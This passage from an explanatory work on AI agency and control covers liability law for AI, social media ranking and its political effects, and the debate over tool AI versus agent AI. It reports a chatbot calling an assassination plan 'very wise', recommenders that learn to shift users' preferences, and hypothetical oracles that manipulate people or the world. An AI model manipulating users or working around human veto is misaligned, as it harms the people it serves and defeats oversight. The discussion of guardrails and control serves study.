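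The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless. An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. In deciding whether a product was defective, courts must also consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

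This almost directly answers Matthias. The manufacturer of the robot dog could not escape liability just because the dog had taught itself to gallop. But the directive covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, not purely financial losses, so it would not help the executive who missed his meeting. Manufacturers can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. In the United States, lawyers still dispute whether a chatbot's answers count as a product or as speech.

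Criminal law leaves a larger gap, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers AI agents that hire people for physical tasks. On the website RentAHuman, one agent offered a job to anyone who would meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. An agent could split a crime into errands that each seem as innocent as this one. The people hired might not know they were taking part in a crime, the user might have asked only for something legal, and the agent cannot have criminal intent. Krook proposes holding users and hired helpers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and creating offences for people who deliberately get around an AI's safeguards. Strict liability seems harsh on the helper, who may know much less than the user about the plan.

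He also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had told a chatbot companion about his plan, and it had replied that this was "very wise". The judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Krook thinks a friend who had said the same things would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime. A prosecutor could charge Chail but not the chatbot. The judge did not focus on whether the company behind it should answer for those replies.

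### Legal personhood, registers and assets

Some American states have ruled out making AI itself answerable. Idaho passed a law denying legal personhood to AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. Both laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment, so the legislators were not reacting only to AI. A *legal person* is anyone or anything that can have legal rights and duties, such as owning property and being sued. Companies are legal persons although they have no minds, and for centuries the law denied many human beings full legal rights. Denying AI personhood therefore decides how courts treat it, not whether it can act by itself.

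Other proposals draw on how people already delegate work to each other. Kolt looks to the law of agency, which deals with problems that AI agents also raise, such as how much authority an agent has, whether it may pass on a task and what it must tell the person it works for. But in American law an agency relationship requires two persons who both agree to it, and software is not a person. Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of managing human agents will work on AI agents. An employer can offer a bonus, check an employee's work or sue a disloyal employee, but AI agents may act too fast for anyone to check their work, and they may make decisions that no one can interpret. He therefore wants new technical and legal arrangements to make AI agents more visible and assign liability for what they do.

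Existing software can establish that an AI agent is genuine and has permission to open a file, but not which person is legally responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues propose registering every agent to at least one legal person and attaching machine-readable legal rules to it. Software would check each action against these rules before the agent carried it out, and withdrawing the registration would end the agent's authority to act. This could give people more control over agents, as well as someone to sue. But people may not register the agents that most need controlling. Blycha and colleagues suggest that organisations should refuse to deal with unregistered agents, which would help only if most organisations did so.

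Fagan considers what to do when a program's owner can't be traced, perhaps because the owner wanted to avoid tax. If such a program runs on a large company's servers, he would often give ownership to the first person who gains access to it and takes charge of it. If the program is more trouble than it is worth, the government could pay a bounty to whoever captures it. This would give the program an owner again, but anyone it had harmed before its capture would still have trouble finding someone to compensate them.

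A bolder idea is to let AI systems have money of their own. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts opposed this in an open letter in 2018, partly because they thought manufacturers would use it to escape responsibility. *How to Count AIs* proposes a kind of corporation, run by AI systems and owned by humans, that could hold property and be sued. A victim could then claim against its assets without working out which copy of a program had done the damage. As with ordinary companies, however, owners might put a dangerous activity into a corporation with very little money, so lawmakers would probably have to require minimum assets or insurance.

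This proposal doesn't require AI to be an agent in the thick sense. Fines can deter a system that takes fewer risks when it stands to lose money, even if, as Sparrow argued, nobody can punish it. But a system deterred only by money may still commit a crime that earns more than the fine.

### Liability without control

People who see AI as a tool can reasonably cite all these laws and rulings as evidence that humans remain legally responsible for it, but the laws and rulings don't show that humans are in control. Courts have long made people pay for things they could not control. In 1860 the English mill owner John Rylands had contractors build a reservoir on top of old mine shafts that he knew nothing about. When it filled, the water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands had not been careless, but in 1868 the House of Lords held him liable because he had collected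 something on his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

The judges did not have to find that Rylands could have stopped the water. Likewise, a court applying the European directive can order a manufacturer to pay for a robot's unexpected behaviour without finding that anyone could have predicted it. If a company is liable for everything its AI does, a victim knows whom to sue, but that liability doesn't show whether anyone at the company had act-level or stopping control.

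Liability can still lead to better control later. A manufacturer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to test its product, limit what it can do and include a way to turn it off, and an insurer may require these measures before selling a policy. This works best when the harm is small enough for the company to pay for and common enough for an insurer to estimate. The European Parliament also suggested a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covered. Such a fund could pay victims of the machines Matthias described without the need to identify a person who was in control.

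## Ranking algorithms compared with broadcasters, from 2009

A person defamed on the radio can find out which producer approved the script, but no employee approves each post in a social media feed, so someone harmed by the feed has no equivalent person to look for. The first feeds put the newest post at the top. In 2009 Facebook introduced the like button and began ordering its news feed by popularity by default, and Twitter and Instagram moved away from purely chronological feeds in 2016. People still write the posts, but a program now does the selection that an editor used to do.

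### How a post gets its place

When a user opens the app, software gathers candidate posts from the accounts they follow and, on many services, from strangers. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to like each post, comment on it or share it. Employees have already decided how many points each reaction is worth. The software multiplies each probability by its points, or *weight*, adds the results and puts the highest scores first:

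score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share)

Arthur Samuel's checkers program also used a weighted sum, but Samuel supplied the features and the program learned most of the weights. In a feed, people set the weights and the software learns to predict users' reactions.

Suppose post A is a photograph of a neighbour's baby and post B is an angry claim about the local school. The user is more likely to like A, but more likely to comment on or share B.

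| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score with weights 1, 15, 30 | Score with equal weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.40 | 0.115 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.24 | 0.10 |

The user sees the angry claim first with the first set of weights and the baby first with the second. The posts and the predictions are the same both times, so whoever set the weights determined the order. But that person never saw either post and may not have thought about schools.

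Real weights have been at least as uneven. When Twitter published much of its ranking code in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author answered 75. In 2017 Facebook began to count emoji reactions, including the angry face, as five likes each, according to internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Its researchers later found that posts attracting angry faces were especially likely to contain misinformation, and in 2020 the company cut the angry face's weight to zero. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and violence and were as active as before. Facebook's staff had design control and used it successfully, but took three years to do so.

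Caplan and boyd stress that engineers build many subjective decisions into such systems, but they also describe results that no engineer chose. Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names common among Black Americans were much more likely to bring up advertisements for arrest records than searches for names common among white Americans. She attributed this to software that learned from users which advertisements attracted clicks. An engineer can explain why post B scored 1.24, but nobody at the social media company has judged whether the claim about the school is true, as Barry Lando had judged whether his witnesses were telling the truth.

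### Radio in Rwanda and Facebook in Myanmar

Two of the worst cases of incitement through a medium can be compared more closely. The Rwandan radio station RTLM began broadcasting in July 1993. In the genocide of April to July 1994, Hutu extremists and their followers killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. RTLM's presenters encouraged the killing as it happened and sometimes read out the names of people to hunt down.

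The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the station's effect in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014). Hills between a village and the transmitter weaken the signal, so otherwise similar Rwandan villages had quite different reception. He compared the number of people from each village who were later prosecuted in local courts for taking part in the violence. He attributed about 10 per cent of the participation, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to RTLM. Much of the effect on militia violence came indirectly, through villages influencing their neighbours.

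The political scientist Scott Straus, who had interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators, argued in 2007 that most had joined because local leaders or other men pressed them to in person, and that the radio's influence was marginal. Other critics have objected that reception is a poor measure of listening. Straus's interviews do not really contradict the estimate, because if RTLM persuaded a few men in a village and they recruited the rest, most of the killers would truthfully name a neighbour as the reason they took part.

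An international tribunal convicted two of the station's founders, Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, in 2003. In 2007 its appeals judges overturned Barayagwiza's convictions for the broadcasts because prosecutors had not proved that he still controlled the staff once the genocide began. They left convictions for his other crimes in place. They also upheld Nahimana's conviction for incitement. He had once got the station to stop broadcasting attacks on United Nations peacekeepers, which the judges took as evidence that he could have stopped its other broadcasts.

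In August 2017 Myanmar's army began an operation against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. For years soldiers, nationalist monks and other users had spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to them, in a country where it was the whole internet for most users. The mission found the company's response slow and ineffective, and called for an independent examination of how far the posts had led to violence. Facebook commissioned a review from the consultancy BSR, which concluded that the company had not done enough to keep people from using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed with that conclusion.

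Both reports were mostly about what Facebook had failed to remove. Amnesty International went further in *The Social Atrocity* (2022), arguing that Facebook's ranking had actively promoted incitement and contributed substantially to the atrocities. One of the internal documents it cited was about a video by Wirathu, a monk known for his speeches against Muslims. More than 70 per cent of the video's views came from people who had watched a different video and then had this one suggested to them by Facebook. The document is from 2020, so it is good evidence of how automatic suggestions can spread such material, but not of how much they did so in 2017.

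In *Nexus*, Harari uses Myanmar as a central example to argue that Facebook's algorithms made fateful decisions by themselves. He told Gardels that companies instructed their algorithms to increase engagement, and the algorithms discovered that the easiest way to do it was through hate, fear and greed, although nobody had told them to spread hatred.

He seems right that nobody at Facebook wanted this and that software selected the posts. By the causal test of agency, a ranking system that adapts to users' reactions through retraining is an agent in the thin sense. But people in Myanmar did want to spread hatred. The New York Times reported in 2018 that the military had assigned hundreds of people to a secret Facebook campaign, which used fake pages about pop stars and other subjects to attract followers. People at Facebook also decided how many moderators to hire, and Reuters found that in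 early 2015 only two of those reviewing problematic posts spoke Burmese.

It is harder to show that the algorithm's choices were decisive. In 2012, when very few people in Myanmar were online, violence in the same region drove about 140,000 people from their homes, most of them Rohingya. The soldiers who burned villages in 2017 were carrying out an organised military operation. Ranking may still have made the violence worse or won it more public support, but nobody has measured its effect in Myanmar as Yanagizawa-Drott measured radio's in Rwanda. Harari's account therefore shows that a program took over part of an editor's job, but not that the outcome depended mainly on how the program did that job.

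Someone at RTLM could have phoned the studio and told a presenter to stop. Facebook's managers could remove a post after they learned about it, or change the ranking weights for everyone, but they could not review each post before people saw it. They had chosen to operate this way in a country with a recent history of ethnic violence, and people can be held responsible for an earlier choice like that even when they did not make the later ones.

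### Experiments on real feeds

During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test what ranking does. They moved randomly chosen volunteers to a chronological feed for three months and compared them with volunteers who kept the usual ranked feed. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less abusive language. The researchers reported in 2023 that they had found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other important attitudes.

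The experiment may not show that ranking does little to change political opinions, as some people concluded. Other researchers pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed in the experiment was probably better than the one users normally had. The volunteers had also used ranked feeds for years, and three months without ranking might not undo any influence it had already had on whom they followed and what they believed.

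Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test this explanation in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* because X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the ranking on as well as off.

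Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved people's opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in any of these attitudes.

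Gauthier and colleagues also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. News organisations wrote about 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11 per cent in the ranked one. Posts by political activists and conservative posts each made up a larger share of the ranked feed. Among participants who started with the chronological feed, about 12 per cent of those who switched to the ranked one followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8 per cent of those who stayed. The chronological feeds of those who switched also contained more conservative posts afterwards, since a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows.

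This plausibly explains why turning a ranking off may achieve so little. Users who turn it off still follow the people they found through it, so the switch prevents further influence without undoing what has already happened. The explanation is not certain, because people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not measure. The estimated effects of turning the ranking on are also based on only about 1,200 people, and they seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Other platforms, or X under different management, might have different effects.

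Neither experiment shows which posts matter. Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and four other researchers tried to find out in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025). They worked without X's cooperation. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes a browser extension that intercepted each participant's feed and sent the political posts to a language model. The model checked each post for eight warning signs, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged those with at least four. The software then reordered the feed in about three seconds.

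The 1,256 participants used X during the summer of the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers left everyone's feeds unaltered for three days. For the next seven, they moved flagged posts far down one group's feeds and added extra flagged posts to another's. Each group had a comparison group whose feeds remained unaltered. At the end, people who had seen fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that American attitudes towards the other party have taken about three years to cool by that much. However, the true warming could plausibly be anywhere between 0.15 and 4 degrees, and the final survey came only a day after the experiment.

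About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University. People could still reach all the same posts by scrolling far enough, and could ignore any of them, but someone else could change their feelings slightly by changing the order. In this case, the researchers had decided in advance which kind of post to move and in which direction, so the ranking was clearly their tool.

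The same experiment also gives a reason to doubt part of Harari's story. Political posts attracted more reactions than other posts, but flagged political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Ranking the flagged posts lower did not measurably reduce how often people used X, liked posts or shared them, although a larger study might find a small loss. If that is generally true, a company could show people less hatred without losing much engagement, and continuing to show it is more of a choice than the phrase "the algorithm discovered" suggests.

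### Users, owners and rankers that change people

Social media companies often answer that users decide what they see. In March 2021 Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, published the essay *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango*, in which he objected to critics who portray people as powerless victims of manipulation. He argued that people choose their friends, pages and groups, and that the software ranks the resulting posts using their past behaviour. He also conceded that people need to see more of how the systems work and have more control over them.

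The experiment on X supports Clegg up to a point. Participants chose to follow the conservative activists, and nobody forced them to keep reading. But they chose from accounts that the ranking had put in front of them, so the ranking partly shaped their choices, which in turn influenced it. They also had no say in the weights. Under the first set of weights in the example, a user who comments on post B to correct it gives it fifteen times as much credit as a like would.

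*Humble tools of divine intervention*, a commentary on the role of algorithms in public opinion, argues that it is a mistake to focus on the user and the algorithm. It describes the algorithm as a tool that owners and their clients use to control others. Twitter's treatment of posts by its owner, Elon Musk, in February 2023 fits this description well. After Musk's post about the Super Bowl got fewer views than one by President Biden, engineers changed the system to show Musk's posts to far more people, according to the newsletter Platformer. During the 2010 midterm elections, Facebook showed some users a button for telling friends that they had voted. Caplan and boyd put the possible gain at 400,000 voters, and report the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's worry that a company could show such a button mainly to one party's supporters.

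Owners can use ranking as a tool, but they may not intend everything a feed does. The conservative tilt on X seems to predate Musk's ownership. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, years before he bought the company. Nobody has shown that the previous owners wanted this. Perhaps conservative posts got more of the reactions that the formula rewarded.

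The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a program rewarded for clicks would learn to make people more predictable. This worry was behind the proposal for safer recommendations that Kenton and colleagues examined. Russell's argument depends on how far ahead the program optimizes for clicks.

A hypothetical user clicks on 30 per cent of gardening posts and 20 per cent of angry political posts, but would click on 50 per cent of the political posts after seeing ten of them. A program that maximises only the chance of the next click always shows gardening, and gets about 9 clicks from 30 posts. A program that maximises clicks over all 30 posts shows only politics, and gets about 12. The first ten posts get about 2 clicks, one fewer than gardening would, but they change the user's habits, so the other twenty get about 10.

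Micah Carroll, Russell and two colleagues found this behaviour in simulations published in 2022. Systems trained to maximise engagement over a long period learned to shift the preferences of simulated users. But the researchers had written the rules for how those preferences changed, so the simulations show that such a system could learn manipulation if real people changed in similar ways. Some companies have built systems that could take later results into account. Google engineers reported in 2019 that they had recommended YouTube videos using reinforcement learning, which can reward a program for later results as well as immediate ones.

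There is less evidence that systems in use have learned to do this. The score in Twitter's published code added up predicted reactions to one post at a time, much like the formula in the example. Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of YouTube and Google Search found little evidence that their algorithms trap people in bubbles of like-minded content. Participants in their own study did change, but a program that only predicts the next like could have changed them by accident, because a post that people enjoy may also persuade them. To confirm Russell's claim, researchers would have to show that the program picked a post because of how it would change the reader, and would have picked another if the first had no such effect. Outsiders can rarely test that, because only the company can run the program on altered data.

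Accidental influence may be no better for the people affected. Nobody at the company intends it and the program is not optimizing for it, so there is no plan that anyone could discover and stop.

### Telephone company, editor or product

American courts have had to decide which older medium a feed resembles, and the answer affects whether a company is liable for it. In January 2017 an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for helping the group, partly by recommending its posts and videos. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Clarence Thomas compared the platforms to email and mobile phones, whose providers do not become accomplices when criminals use them. He wrote that the algorithms seemed "agnostic as to the nature of the content", because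 they matched any post with whoever was likely to view it.

A year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the companies argued that they were more like newspapers. Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. In 1974 the Court had struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised, because it interfered with editors' choices. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, reasoned that a platform also expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. The Court sent both cases back for further analysis without finally deciding whether the laws were valid. It also left open whether this reasoning covers feeds that respond only to what users do.

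That gap matters because the simplest feeds are of this kind. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion what would happen if owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove hateful content. If the AI determines what counts as hateful, she was unsure whether a human being with a right to free speech has made the choice. Her question also applies to posts A and B. An employee who gives comments fifteen times the weight of likes has made a decision, but it is hard to find a message about the local school in that decision.

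The comparison with an editor can also weaken the companies' protection from lawsuits. Section 230 of a 1996 law generally protects online services from liability for content that other people post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the mother of Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after imitating a "blackout challenge" video, sued the company for recommending such videos to her daughter. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that if a ranked feed is the platform's own expression, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Moody*, then so is a recommendation, and Section 230 does not protect it. Another appeals court disagreed in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), brought by the daughter of a pastor murdered by a white supremacist. It reasoned that publishers ordinarily arrange other people's material, so Section 230 covers that work even when an algorithm does it.

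A chatbot does not fit this pattern, because no other user wrote its words. After 14-year-old Sewell Setzer killed himself in 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, whose chatbot he had been talking to for months. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway discussed Barrett's opinion and declined, at that stage of the case, to hold that the output was speech. She let claims about defects in the app's design continue, as for any other product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

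Lawyers for young social media users have also concentrated on design. A 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, or Kaley, blamed Instagram and YouTube for harming her mental health as a child. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), her lawyers avoided Section 230 by focusing on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which loads more posts whenever the user nears the end. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta over harm to children.

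On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). She had instructed the jurors not to base their decision on what users posted, and she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had caused harm independently of its content (Legal Reader, *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*). Meta appealed in July, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would also appeal.

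The appeal will probably depend on whether design can be separated from content. Meta has some reason to say that the lawsuit is an attempt to get around Section 230, since infinite scroll would not hook anyone if the posts were dull. But broadcasters never had a feature that detected when a particular child was about to stop watching and showed that child something else. KGM's lawyers could criticise that feature, which its designers had chosen deliberately, without objecting to any post. Ranking is harder to classify because it is a design feature whose whole purpose is to select the content people see.

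No second jury in Los Angeles has decided the matter. The next trial there was to hear claims by two teenagers, known as S.J. and K.D.B., against Meta and Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Meta settled with K.D.B. at the end of October, after jury selection had begun, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), and Snap settled with both teenagers on 2 November. Two other teenagers whose cases the court had selected for trial had already settled or dropped their claims, as *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports. That left more than 3,000 similar cases pending in California's courts and thousands more in federal court, with one contested verdict to guide them.

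Governments have had more success than individual plaintiffs. On 26 August, Meta settled with nearly every American state and territory. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the amount at $17.1 billion, while news reports put it at around $18 billion. Payment of $5 billion of this depends on the states reaching similar agreements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $25 billion in a separate case, after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta has said it will appeal.

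The agreement with the states is an example of collective control because elected officials forced changes to a design that no single user could alter. But settlements also limit what the public learns about who made the original decisions. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settlements spare executives from testifying and keep internal documents out of public view. Lando had to answer questions about one television report for more than a year, but the settlements spared Mark Zuckerberg, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Snap chief executive Evan Spiegel, who had all been expected to testify in the November trial.

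## The proposal to build AI only as a tool, from 2012

Infinite scroll and ranking by engagement were design choices, and the companies could have made others. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky suggested that developers make a similar choice about AI before it became very powerful. He thought they could build *tool AI*, which gives advice and leaves people to act on it, instead of a machine that pursues a goal. Karnofsky was an executive at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was assessing the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected someone to build a machine far more intelligent than people. The institute assumed that such a machine would pursue some goal and that nobody could stop it, so it wanted to work out how to give the machine a goal that humans could live with.

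### Plans without execution

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, took Google Maps as his model. The software scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that share a first step and differ in the second:

1. Calculate which action, A, would do best on some measure, P, given a fixed set of data, D.
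2. A tool then shows A to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent carries out A.

He argued that in most software, programmers can separate these steps and write only the tool's version of the second. He saw no reason to expect such a program to deceive anyone, because neither step involves getting A carried out. If the program needed more data, it could recommend how to collect them, and people would decide whether to do so. If developers used it to design a better version of itself, they could stop after a set number of rounds.

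Karnofsky uses "agent" more narrowly than the thin sense of the word. He counts a route planner as a tool because the driver decides whether to follow the route. His proposal is therefore a way of keeping act-level control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, objected in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that an instruction to show people plans without carrying them out is easy to write in English but very hard to program. No program can examine every possible plan, so the one it shows depends on the shortcuts it takes while searching. Explaining the plan may be harder still. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to verify that the protein would fold as predicted.

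Developers could respond by having the program choose explanations that people understand, but the program would then be choosing what to say based on how it affects them. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader's comment, in which a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI tells him that he will die soon whatever he does, and he kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

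That can happen only if the program chooses its words for their effects. A program that displayed its calculation in a fixed format, as a map does, would avoid the danger, but that format doesn't help much when the calculation covers billions of chess positions. Users depend more on the program's choice of what to leave out when it has to simplify more.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed both designs in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called a system that answers questions an *oracle*. People can confine an oracle to a sealed computer, and some answers, such as the factors of a very large number, are hard to find but easy to check. But an oracle with the goal of answering correctly might influence the world to make its questions easier, and its owner could use honest answers to seize power.

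Bostrom also doubted that leaving out goals would make a powerful tool safe, because a program that searches widely enough can find solutions its designers never considered. He described an experiment in which researchers used software to evolve a circuit that would produce a regular oscillating signal. The resulting circuit worked as a radio and picked up the signal from nearby computers. Bostrom thought it might be better to build an agent deliberately, and design its goals, than to have a search produce something like one by accident. The circuit software tested its candidates on real hardware, however, and could not have found the radio solution in a simulation that left out the other computers. Karnofsky's insistence on fixed data would prevent some surprises of this kind, but it would not prevent a harmful plan that looks harmless to the person reading it.

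### Why people might let a tool act

Karnofsky expected developers to build tools by default, since nearly all the software he knew worked that way. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without waiting for a person's approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders on their own, because getting approval would be more trouble than it was worth.

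Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, turned this observation into an argument that tool AI would not last. "Want" is a figure of speech here for the pressure on the people who build and use these systems. The economic half of his argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a whole process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If a person takes a share *h* of the total time, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, then

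overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a program takes five minutes to assess an insurance claim and a clerk takes another five to approve it, so *h* is 0.5. If the program becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes only about 1.8 times faster, and no improvement to the program can more than double the overall speed. The clerk's share of the time rises from half to about nine-tenths, so the company could gain more by removing the clerk as the program gets faster.

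People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a computer play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Gwern says that by around 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square. Chess favours his argument, however, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Where the goal is less clear, a person may catch an error that a faster program would repeat, as when a clerk notices that the program is refusing claims the company meant to pay.

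Speed also makes mistakes expensive. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes after faulty software sent unintended orders. Gwern finds this unsurprising, since no high-speed trading firm could have many people checking its orders.

The technical half of the argument is that systems that can choose what to compute, ask or try also learn better. If a part fails at some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, an engineer can find that temperature to within a degree in about ten tests by always testing the middle of the remaining range. Testing at random temperatures would take a thousand tests or more. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, but became superhuman only after playing against itself and trying positions not in the records.

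Gwern adds that the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always limit itself to giving advice. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that people should give up their veto. He also counts very different things as actions. Nobody needs to approve a network's choice of which part of a photograph to examine, and developers could let a program pick its own training examples while still forbidding it to send an email. His technical argument against tool AI is stronger where the useful information comes from acting in the world, for instance by running laboratory experiments.

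Language models seemed at first to count against the technical half, because they became very capable by predicting fixed collections of text that they had not chosen. But Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model trained this way, could imitate agents. If a model can predict what a determined person would do next, someone can connect it to software that carries out the predicted actions.

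He also points out that even Google Maps does more than inform. So many drivers follow its routes that it changes the traffic and can make driving in an area worse for everyone. People who live on a newly popular shortcut can't stop the extra traffic, even though each driver is free to refuse the suggested turn. As with McLuhan's railway, people can control each journey without controlling what happens to the city.

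### Many services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford, questioned in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) whether highly capable AI had to be a single mind-like system. He proposed thinking of AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a task. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and developers could make progress without them. Scott Alexander's *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* gives the example of a future Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and their puns better than any human translator. It would still be only a translation app, and would not try to take over the world or even to become a better translator.

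Drexler argues in his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, that the ability to develop new AI services would itself amount to general intelligence. Research and development also consists of tasks, and some services could collect data, propose designs, and train and test new systems. Together they could produce a bridge-design service when someone asked for one. This is his answer to the objection that a translation app, unlike a general intelligence, cannot learn to design a bridge.

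Whether such a collection acts as an agent depends on how people connect its parts. A furniture shop might have separate services for forecasting demand, setting prices, ordering stock and placing advertisements. If a manager reads each result and decides what to do with it, the shop has four tools. But she could instead link the services, so that each passes its results directly to the next, and give the whole system a monthly profit target. If customers then began to distrust discounts, the system would stop offering them without anyone deciding that it should. By the causal test, the system would be an agent in the thin sense, even though each service does only its own job.

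Drexler can accept this. In a later passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that he took the importance of concerns about agents for granted. The advantage of his design is that it has separate parts, so the manager can set a spending limit between the forecast and the order, or inspect what passes between them, which would be much harder inside one large network. But doing so slows her down, and delay was also the reason Gwern's insurance company had for removing its clerk.

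### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, wants to remove the goals from the first of Karnofsky's steps as well. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and his colleagues expect the system to help scientists, act as a guardrail on AI agents, and support research on building more capable AI safely.

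The guardrail depends on the system's uncertainty about its own theories. Suppose an AI agent at a chemical plant proposes to open a valve. Under one theory, which the system considers 90 per cent likely, the risk of a leak is 1 per cent. Under another, which it considers 10 per cent likely, the risk is 40 per cent. The combined risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049, or about 5 per cent. If the plant's owners have set a limit of 2 per cent, the guardrail blocks the action, although the more likely theory on its own would have allowed it.

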